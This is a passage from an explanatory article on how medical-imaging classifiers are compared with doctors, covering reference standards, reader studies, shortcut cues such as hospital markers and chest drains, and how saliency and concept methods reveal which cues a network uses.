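The change of reference standard is only one possible reason for the drop. Guan and colleagues also used a different selection of test images and kept the test graders' labels out of training. They say this exclusion put their network at a disadvantage, whereas the 2016 network could learn from some of the people whose labels were later used to test it. Because studies can differ in these ways, comparing a classifier's score in one study with a doctor's score in another can mislead.

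Adjudication also can't show that a classifier beats the adjudicators, because the specialists' consensus is correct by definition. It can show only that the classifier beats individual doctors.

### Biopsies for the disagreements

A biopsy or later follow-up can show that the whole panel was wrong. In the original example, perfect outcome labels would give the classifier its true score of 95% and the expert 90%. If 5% of the outcome labels were wrong at random, the scores would fall to 90.5% and 86%, but the gap would shrink only from 5 points to 4.5. Errors linked to the opinion of either the classifier or the expert are more serious, as when only patients whom a radiologist found suspicious have a biopsy.

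In a yes-or-no task, a team can find out whether the classifier or the expert is more accurate by getting outcomes only for the images on which they disagree. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the image doesn't affect the difference between their accuracies. The classifier is right on 95 of the 140 disagreements and the expert on the other 45, a difference of 50 images in 1,000, or 5 percentage points. With outcomes for about 60 disagreements, which it could expect to find among 430 images, the team would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. This is far less work than having five experts read thousands of images, and it doesn't require either of the assumptions that Xu and colleagues make.

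Biopsying only the disagreements does not show how accurate the classifier or the expert is. If the team assumed that every agreed answer was correct, it would overestimate both, putting the classifier's accuracy at 95.5% and the expert's at 90.5%. The overestimate is much larger with the faint tumours, because one expert and the copying network both overlook a tumour on 10% of the scans, and the team would never check these. It would correctly find that the expert was better, but would put the network's accuracy at 97.5% instead of 87.5%.

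If doctors consider a patient's scan healthy, they may also be unable to justify a biopsy just because a classifier disagrees. For those patients, the team has to wait for follow-up.

### Keeping the reference standard uncertain

Where no outcome is available, a team can at least record how sure it is of each label. In the example with five independent experts and two equally common answers, a 4–1 vote is right about 99.9% of the time. A 3–2 vote is right 90% of the time, the same as a single expert, because the two votes against cancel two of the three in favour. About 8% of the images produce a 3–2 vote, but they account for about 95% of the majority's mistakes. A team could send those images for adjudication, or report the classifier's results on them separately.

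Statistical methods can treat the true answers as unknown and estimate them together with each labeller's accuracy. Guan and colleagues trace this work to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. A computer starts with a provisional answer for each image, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each labeller's accuracy. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate labellers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Researchers can include the classifier as one more labeller.

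The simplest case needs no computer. If two readers have accuracies a and b, make independent errors and are equally accurate on diseased and healthy cases, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The experts in the first example agree with each other on 82% of images, so (2a − 1)² is 0.64 and a is 0.90. The classifier agrees with each of them on 86%, so 0.8 × (2b − 1) is 0.72 and b is 0.95. The formula recovers both true accuracies from the agreement figures alone.

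The formula works only because the errors are independent. For the faint tumours, where they are not, it would put the experts' accuracy at 98.0% instead of 90%, the copying network's at 99.5% instead of 87.5%, and the perfect classifier's at 91.7% instead of 100%. More elaborate versions can allow for some dependence between readers, but they require an assumption about its form.

### Fair tests for the human readers

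A comparison can be unfair to the doctors even if the reference standard is perfect. In a reader study, doctors read a fixed set of images, and researchers compare their answers with the classifier's. The doctors and the classifier see the same cases, but the study can differ from the doctors' normal work in ways that change the result.

A radiologist in a clinic usually knows why the patient came and can look at earlier scans. A study that withholds this information tests who reads an isolated image better. This is useful for investigating what information the image contains, but a win for the classifier doesn't show that it would outperform the doctor in the clinic. In their mammography test, McKinney and colleagues gave the six radiologists this information when it was available.

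The disease can also be more common in a test than in routine practice. In that test, 24% of the women developed cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the British women whose routine readings the team also studied. Doctors who notice that about a quarter of the cases are cancer may become more willing to call a case suspicious, and doctors who know that no patient depends on the answer may take less care.

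The comparison can instead favour the doctors if they helped set the reference standard. In the first example, an expert on a panel of three agrees with its majority 91.0% of the time, while an equally good outsider agrees with it 87.8% of the time. The expert scores higher only because their own vote counts towards the majority. Researchers should therefore compare a classifier with doctors who had no part in setting the standard.

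Researchers can avoid the artificial setting by comparing the classifier with the decisions that doctors made in routine care. In routine care, doctors have their usual information and their decisions have real consequences, but they also work under time pressure and follow different local habits. A classifier that outperforms them may be more skilled, or it may only be more consistent than a busy department.

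### Heart scans judged by repeat scans and by deaths

Research on ejection fraction illustrates several of these choices. Ejection fraction is the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out with each beat. Cardiologists use it to decide who needs certain drugs or an implanted defibrillator. To calculate it from an MRI scan, a clinician or a program outlines the chamber when it is fullest and when it is emptiest. This is a measurement rather than a classification, but it has the same problem of finding an independent standard to judge by, since nobody can open the chest to check the volume.

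In *Precision measurement of cardiac structure and function in cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, Davies, Augusto and colleagues (2022) call it "fundamentally flawed" to treat expert outlines as the truth. They instead used pairs of scans from 109 people, who left the scanner between the two. The heart had little time to change, so most of the difference between the two measurements was error. The typical variation in ejection fraction was 6.0% for clinicians and 4.2% for the team's network. When clinicians measured the same scan twice, their results varied by 5.1%, while the network's did not vary.

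A program that gave every patient an ejection fraction of 60% would be perfectly repeatable, so two observers also looked for anatomically wrong outlines and found them in 72 of 34,486 images. Many involved conditions missing from the training data. In one case, the network labelled a blood clot as heart muscle.

A study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, led by George Joy of City St George's, University of London, compared how well a network's ejection fractions and those that clinicians had recorded in routine reports predicted which patients would die. The measurements that predict death more accurately presumably contain more information about the patients' health. IBTimes Australia's *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds, Slightly Outperforming Doctors* reports that the study covered 27,382 consecutive patients at one centre in London and one in Pittsburgh,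 of whom 3,458 died during a median follow-up of 5.6 years.

HealthDay (2026) reports the results using the C index and the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The C index, which is similar to the AUC, is the probability that, of two patients, the one who died earlier had the higher predicted risk. The AIC measures how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity.

| Network's advantage over clinicians | Ejection fraction alone | Adjusted for age and sex |
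|---|---|---|
| Gain in C index | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| Difference in AIC | 161 | 59 |

On its own, the network's measurement put about 33 more pairs of patients per 1,000 in the right order. When both models also included age and sex, the gain was 4 pairs per 1,000.

The network almost certainly learned from clinicians' outlines, not from data on which patients died. IBTimes Australia names Rhodri Davies as its inventor and describes a tool previously developed to outline the left ventricle on different makes of scanner. This matches the network in the 2022 paper. To train that network, three cardiology trainees outlined the heart in scans of 1,923 patients, and one expert with more than 15 years' experience reviewed and adjusted their work. When the network produced implausible outlines, the team traced them to mistakes in the training data and corrected those mistakes. Training therefore rewarded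 the network for drawing the outline a careful clinician would draw, not for detecting signs of approaching death.

Consistency can explain most or all of its advantage. Clinicians differ in whether they count the small muscles inside the chamber as part of the blood volume, and some favour round numbers near treatment thresholds, according to IBTimes Australia. The network follows the same convention every time. Its ejection fractions were lower on average than the clinicians', but a constant difference would not change how the patients rank, so it could not improve the C index.

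The network was compared with routine reports, not with clinicians who re-read every scan under controlled conditions. The result suggests that its measurements of ejection fraction are more informative than those these two centres made in practice. The 2022 experiment is better evidence about skill because the clinicians worked on the same pairs of scans as the network, but there were only three of them, all from one centre.

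There are two likely reasons why the gain shrank. Age is a strong predictor of death, so when both models include it, it determines the order of most pairs, and a better heart measurement can change only the close ones. The network's measurement may also have reflected age and sex more faithfully than the clinicians' did, in which case part of the original 0.033 came from information that any doctor already has. *Precision, prognosis, and clinical performance of rounded and trabecular segmentation* (Joy, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that ejection fraction does differ by sex, with a later version of the network measuring an average of 66.5% in healthy women and 63.8% in healthy men. We can't tell from the published summary figures how much each reason contributed.

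The remaining advantage is probably real but small. In the other 2026 paper, Joy and colleagues counted a difference of more than 4 in AIC as a better fit, and 59 is far above that. They counted a difference of 0.05 in the C index as significantly better discrimination, and even the unadjusted gain of 0.033 is below that. With 3,458 deaths, a study can detect differences too small to matter for most patients, though they may matter near a treatment threshold. When Joy and colleagues compared two ways of drawing the outline, 44 of 1,215 patients crossed the 35% threshold that doctors often use for implanting a defibrillator. Several members of the group own shares in or advise a company that licenses the technology.

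The clinicians had probably recorded something that the network missed. Adding their measurements to a model that already had the network's improved the fit by 7.5 on the chi-squared scale, and chance alone would produce an improvement of more than 3.8 only one time in twenty. Adding the network's measurements to a model that already had the clinicians' improved the fit by much more, 168.

Death is also an indirect test of a measurement's accuracy. Many causes of death have nothing to do with the left ventricle, so even a perfectly measured ejection fraction would predict death only moderately well. A program that mistook signs of old age for a weak heartbeat could predict death better than clinicians while measuring the heart less accurately. Adjusting for age removes much of this advantage, but not any advantage from other signs of poor health that affect the measurement.

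## When the extra accuracy comes from the wrong cues

A network that can find unknown signs of disease can also learn to recognise a hospital's scanner. If that hospital treats sicker patients than others do, recognising its scanner helps the network predict disease. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the label in the data at hand but has no stable link to the disease.

Better labels don't remove shortcuts, because biopsy results can be correct for every patient and still be positive more often at one hospital than at another.

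### How recognising a hospital can look like skill

Suppose a test includes 100 patients from each of two hospitals. Thirty of the patients at hospital A have the disease, but only one at hospital B does. One network recognises only the hospital, so it gives all of A's images the same high score and all of B's the same low score. A second network also scores all of A's images above all of B's, but it has some ability to read them, and correctly ranks 75% of pairs from the same hospital. An expert correctly ranks 80% of pairs, whether the images come from the same hospital or different ones.

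The AUC compares each of the 31 diseased patients with each of the 169 healthy ones and counts a tie as half right.

| Patients compared | Number of pairs | Network that recognises only the hospital | Network that also reads the images | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased at A, healthy at B | 2,970 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Both at A | 2,100 | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Both at B | 99 | 50% | 75% | 80% |
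| Diseased at B, healthy at A | 70 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| **AUC** | 5,239 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The first network gets an AUC of 0.78 without detecting any disease. The second appears to beat the expert by 0.88 to 0.80, although the expert is more accurate within each hospital. More than half of the pairs compare a diseased patient at A with a healthy one at B, and the network gets all of these right by recognising the hospital from the scanner, whereas the expert looks only for disease.

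If 15 patients at each hospital had the disease, the first network's AUC would fall to 0.5. The second network's would fall to 0.63, below the 0.75 it could have reached by ignoring the hospital. But a team that sets aside a random part of its data for testing will not notice the problem, because the test images come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

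Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this effect in 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a group of hospitals in Indiana. On a combined test set from Mount Sinai and the NIH, sorting the X-rays by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

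A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because it includes easy comparisons between images from different hospitals. On images from Indiana, which had supplied no training data, the AUC was 0.815.

The hospitals differed in many ways, so the team ran an experiment that varied only how common pneumonia was at each. The team drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall share with pneumonia in each group at 5%.

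| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two hospitals that supplied the training images, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. As the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals grew, the network seemed to get better on their images but showed no such gain on Indiana's.

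This is strong evidence that shortcuts inflate internal results, but weaker evidence that they make a network worse elsewhere, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the estimates there are imprecise. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana than the networks trained on only one (0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756), although these differences could also be due to chance.

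A separate network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. But covering the marker would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

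Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The team learned about the difference in scanners only after looking through the images by hand.

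### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In the worst case, all the diseased images come from one source and all the healthy ones from another. Early in the pandemic, several research groups built COVID-19 detectors from such data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this approach by combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. They also built a second dataset entirely from images from one region of Spain, although the healthy and COVID-19 images still came from different collections.

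*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that the network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. The network trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on images from the first dataset. The team tried ten network designs, including some made specifically for COVID-19, and all lost accuracy in a similar way.

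To find out which cues the networks used, the researchers swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a healthy one. For the healthy X-ray, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the COVID-19 X-ray, it fell only from 99.99% to about 99%, so the marker wasn't the only cue. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 X-rays, also raised the estimate.

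Removing one shortcut may leave others. The team cropped the text and markers out of the images and retrained the network, but it did no better on outside data. DeGrave suggests that the network relied on other differences between the sources instead, such as how much of the image the lungs fill.

Collecting the COVID-19 and healthy X-rays from the same hospitals over the same period did help. A third dataset built this way had only about a twentieth as many images as the second, but the network trained on it had an AUC of 0.80 on outside images, compared with 0.70 for the network trained on the second. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also suggests that the way people assemble the data matters. Its detectors found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical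 professionals.

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is a warning sign that a classifier uses shortcuts, but it can use them without any drop. In both of the original datasets, men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 patients than of the other patients, and a network could recognise a patient's sex from the X-rays in either dataset. Using sex as a cue would therefore have raised the AUC on outside images too.

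### Surgical ink and chest drains

Some shortcuts come from the way doctors treat patients. Before removing a suspicious mole, a doctor may mark the skin around it with violet ink, so ink is likely to be more common in pictures of melanomas than in pictures of harmless moles. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested an approved skin cancer classifier on pictures of the same moles before and after someone drew on the surrounding skin. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the ink led the classifier to rate several harmless moles as more suspicious, which significantly lowered its specificity. DeGrave's dissertation cites the result as evidence that the classifier relied partly on the ink.

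Comparing pictures of the same mole with and without ink is more convincing than comparing marked and unmarked patients. Doctors mark the moles that worry them, so those moles would look different even without ink. Using the same mole in both pictures rules out that difference as an explanation.

Chest drains cause a more dangerous version of the problem. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is much easier to see on an X-ray than the air. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the cases the network had missed noticed that many had no drain, then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the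 test set had one.

| Cases of pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so these easy cases dominated the overall figure. But doctors have already diagnosed and started treating a patient who has a drain. The network is most needed for patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed, and it was much worse at finding them. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department such a network might clear patients because they have no drain. Drains are common everywhere, so a test at another hospital could easily give the same reassuring average.

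### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification: a single label covers several kinds of case, and the network does badly on one of them. Shortcuts are one possible cause. Others are that the cases are rare or hard to see. Another network detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures.

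Poor labels can have the same effect. In a set of limb X-rays sorted into normal and abnormal, only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were labelled abnormal. The network's AUC was 0.76 for this disease and 0.98 for X-rays showing metal implants.

One remedy is to label the subgroups in the test set and report results for each, but this works only for subgroups that somebody has thought of. A doctor can instead look for patterns among the network's mistakes, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may miss a rare pattern.

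Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search by grouping images close together in the network's representation, then comparing error rates between groups. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in a group with few errors showed drains, compared with 17% in a group with many. This would have led a doctor towards the problem. On the limb X-rays, the method failed to separate the subgroups.

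Researchers are still working on these searches. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the records developers have, such as age or sex, often don't match the groups on which a network fails. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a problem with grouping images by their representation. Training tends to make a network ignore irrelevant differences in how images were taken, so those differences may hardly show up in the representation even when they cause errors.

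### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

A network can sometimes predict a label that has no plausible connection to the image. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The study used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. ZME Science reports that the networks were right 73% of the time about beer and 63% about beans.

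Accuracy figures like these are hard to interpret without knowing how many people avoid beer. If 70% did, a network could be right 70% of the time by predicting that everyone does. But the researchers concluded that the results were due neither to chance nor to signs of beer drinking in the knee.

More likely, the X-rays contain information about who the patients are and where they had the scan, which is linked to what they eat and drink. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the clues went beyond race and sex, and that a network could even learn the year of an X-ray.

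The beer result is easy to dismiss because nobody believes it, but equally accurate predictions of something plausible, such as future arthritis, might be mistaken for a discovery. A network that predicts something no expert can see in an image therefore needs closer checking than one that detects a familiar sign. This applies to the network that predicted knee pain better than radiologists' grades did, and to those that predict heart disease from images of the eye.

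### Networks that identify a patient's race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. The researchers used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category rather than a biological one. Their data included three sets of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients, as well as CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

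The researchers then checked whether simpler facts about the patients could explain the result. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from other hospitals | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans from other hospitals | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
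| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

Predictions from these facts were all far less accurate than predictions from the images. The networks also worked about as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease, and on images in which the team had removed the brightest areas to hide differences in bone density. They still worked when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. However, a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group had an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, although balancing the data may have left fewer images for training.

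The signal was spread across the image. When the team divided the X-rays into nine squares, a single square was usually enough to identify race almost as well as the whole image. Networks could also identify race in images filtered to leave only the finest detail, which the radiologists on the team could not even recognise as X-rays. Accuracy fell when the researchers blurred the images or added noise, but stayed above chance even at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels.

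*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way technicians take an X-ray affects a network's predictions of race. Some of the signal the network uses may therefore come from differences in how hospitals take X-rays rather than differences between patients' bodies.

The ability also varies with the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from another institution. Their predictions of race were much less accurate and apparently relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

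### From encoding race to using it

A diagnostic network may learn information about patients' race without anyone training it to. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86, so the network's representation already contained much of the information needed to predict race.

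Finding racial information in a network that reads X-rays doesn't show that the network uses race to diagnose disease. Networks pretrained only on everyday photographs encode about as much racial information from X-rays as networks trained to diagnose, which suggests that learning to diagnose adds little. To show that race affects a diagnosis, researchers would need to change the racial signal while keeping the signs of disease the same, and see whether the prediction changed.

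Gichoya and colleagues argue that networks appear to use a patient's race, but their evidence is indirect. They cite earlier work in which chest X-ray networks wrongly called Black patients healthy more often than White patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* explains that a patient wrongly called healthy may get no treatment. However, such gaps tend to disappear after researchers adjust for age, sex and the mix of diseases, so a network may treat groups differently without using race.

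One response is to train networks so that they encode less demographic information or perform equally well for each group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this could reduce the gaps between groups at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but that the gaps tended to return at new hospitals. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Zhang recommends that hospitals with enough data train models on their own patients. This would make the training data more like the patients the model will see, but it would not remove shortcuts within the hospital, such as recognising which department's scanner took the image at Mount Sinai.

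Removing the racial signal may be impossible without making the diagnosis less accurate, because the signal is spread through the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues instead recommend measuring a network's performance separately for each racial group, which requires datasets to record patients' race.

### Signs of risk that are not signs of disease

Some cues, such as age, fall between clear shortcuts and signs of disease. An enlarged heart is more common in older people, as *RoentMod* notes, and a network can estimate age from a chest X-ray. Age is a real risk factor, and the link holds at other hospitals. But a network that relies on age is estimating how likely the condition is in people of that age, not detecting it in the patient.

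Suppose that 20% of older patients and 2% of younger ones have a disease. A network that recognises only age would have an AUC of about 0.73 in a test with equal numbers of older and younger patients, but among the older patients it would be no better than chance. A doctor who knows the patient's age learns nothing from the score, and may be misled by it. If the doctor has already put the risk at 20% because of the patient's age, and then raises it because the score is high, the doctor has counted age twice.

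Portable X-ray machines provide a similar cue, because staff use them for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. Zech and colleagues point out that such a cue may work at many hospitals but still have little clinical use, since the doctors know how ill their patients are.

Whether such a cue is useful depends on the task. A public health programme with only an archive of images might benefit from a network that estimates age and general health from them, but a radiologist deciding whether a particular patient has a pneumothorax needs evidence about that patient's lung. One way to test whether the cue is useful is to check whether adding the network's score to what doctors already know improves their predictions. When Poplin and colleagues added their retinal network to a standard heart-risk calculator, the AUC did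 not improve.

### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

A classifier can also inherit shortcuts from the pretrained model it is built on. If that model's representation makes the hospital or the patient's race easy to recognise, every classifier built on it can use that information. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents tools for finding shortcuts in such representations, warns that a shortcut can spread this way to many tasks.

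RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes a test of a pretrained chest X-ray model on 127,118 images. The features the model used to detect disease differed significantly between male and female patients and between Asian and Black patients, and its accuracy varied between groups. As noted earlier, pretrained pathology models also reveal which medical centre an image came from.

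This danger is less certain than that from the chest drains or the COVID-19 markers. A pretrained model describes many properties of an image, and a classifier trained on balanced data gains little from using the irrelevant ones. But if the team's data link a hospital to the disease, the classifier doesn't have to learn to recognise the hospital, because the pretrained model has already learned to.

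A simple test for shortcuts is to cover the part of the image where the disease would appear. If the network can still make the diagnosis, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, used this test and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray networks. The accuracy figures for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no such evidence, but the researchers caution that a network can still use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye.

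## What explanation methods reveal about a classifier's cues

Explanation methods can reveal cues that nobody has thought of, whereas covering part of an image or swapping the markers on two X-rays tests a cue that somebody already suspects. Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. Concept methods search the network's representation for properties that people have names for. Counterfactual images show how an image would have to differ to get a different prediction.

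### From gradients to heat maps

A saliency method takes a trained network and one image, and produces a map with a value for each pixel. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the network's score changes as a pixel gets brighter. If a network took only two pixels as input and its score was 3 × first pixel − 1 × second pixel, the gradients would be 3 and −1. The map would show that the first pixel affects the score more and that brightening the second lowers it. In a real network, the gradients differ from image to image and accurately predict the effect of only very small changes in brightness.

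*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the brightness of its pixel. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients over a series of images, from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the real image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network.

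Grad-CAM, a common choice in medical papers, works on the network's last convolutional layer, which records how strongly each of several hundred learned patterns is present in each cell of a coarse grid covering the image. Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the score for a disease is to each pattern. For each cell, it then multiplies each pattern's sensitivity by its strength there and adds up the results. If patterns A and B have sensitivities of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their strengths are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where their strengths are 1 and 3 gets −0.1, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. Finally, it stretches the grid over the image as a heat map.

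Grad-CAM is popular because it is simple and needs no change to the network, according to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*. But its maps are blurry, because many networks reduce a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell then covers 32 × 32 pixels, and the map can't outline anything smaller.

### Maps that barely change when the network is destroyed

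A heat map can look convincing because it highlights the right organ, yet depend more on the image than on the network. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that depends on what the network learned should change completely by the end.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the team randomised layers of the network. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised. Maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomised, although their positive and negative values were scrambled.

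In a second test, the team trained a new network on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could also mistake some of the other methods' maps for real explanations.

The arithmetic of gradient × input explains part of this. The background of a handwritten digit has a brightness of zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape appears in the map even if the gradients are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) computed integrated gradients without multiplying by the image, and randomising the network did change those maps. Guided backpropagation has a different problem. Its maps look much like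 the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. On an X-ray, such a program would trace the heart and ribs, which might look medically sensible.

The result of the randomisation test depends on the images used, as Yona and Greenfeld showed in a 2021 paper cited in *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), so the test can't settle by itself which method is better. Passing it is also only a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A method that passes produces maps that depend on the network, but the maps may still be misleading about which cue the network uses.

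### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well seven saliency methods located ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference standard, and others outlined the same findings for comparison. The team scored overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hits, where the hottest point on the saliency map fell inside the reference outline.

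Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was about 30% lower. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower. It had higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, one of them consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

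Some maps were poor even though the classifier was accurate. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, yet the map's hottest point was on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the map was wrong or the network was using another part of the image. If a network detects a pneumothorax from the chest drain, for example, a map that correctly marks the drain will score worse against an outline of the trapped air than a misleading map that marks the air.

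Clinicians' ratings of heat maps have the same weakness. In *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. These maps usually marked places where a doctor would look, but the classifier may have used different features there from the ones a doctor would see. The review also covered only images that the classifier got right.

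Even a perfectly accurate map shows only where a cue is. A highlighted patch at the top of a lung could mean that the network responded to trapped air, a drain or the texture of a rib. In a mole, dark pigment, an irregular pattern and a mixture of colours can all occupy the same pixels. A cue such as the tint of a photograph has no particular location, so a map can hardly show it.

### Testing a network for a named concept

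Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method from 2017, starts with a concept that a person has chosen. It measures how sensitive a trained model is to that concept, without changing the model (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026, *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*).

To find out whether a retinopathy classifier uses haemorrhages, a team would collect photographs with haemorrhages and others without. It would run both sets through the network and train a simple linear classifier to separate their representations. The direction that leads most directly from one set to the other stands for the concept. The team would then take photographs of diseased eyes, move each one's representation slightly in that direction, and check whether the disease score rises:

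change in score ≈ size of the step × (gradient of the score · concept direction)

The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which the change is positive. If the score were 90%, the team would repeat the procedure with directions calculated from random sets of photographs to see how often a score that high arises by chance.

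TCAV measures a concept's effect on the prediction, which is more than showing that a representation contains some information, such as a patient's race. But the direction used for a concept may also capture other features that occur with it. If most of the photographs with haemorrhages came from an older camera, moving in the haemorrhage direction would also make the representation more like that of a photograph from that camera. A team can also test only the concepts it has thought of.

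### Splitting a representation into features

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts. It is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a representation as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any one image. In *SCALE* (2026), which studies microscope images of cancer, the representation of each small square of tissue has 1,536 numbers and the autoencoder turns them into 12,288 features. The calculation has two steps:

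features = max(0, W₁ × representation + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂

Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise

squared difference between representation and reconstruction + λ × sum of the features

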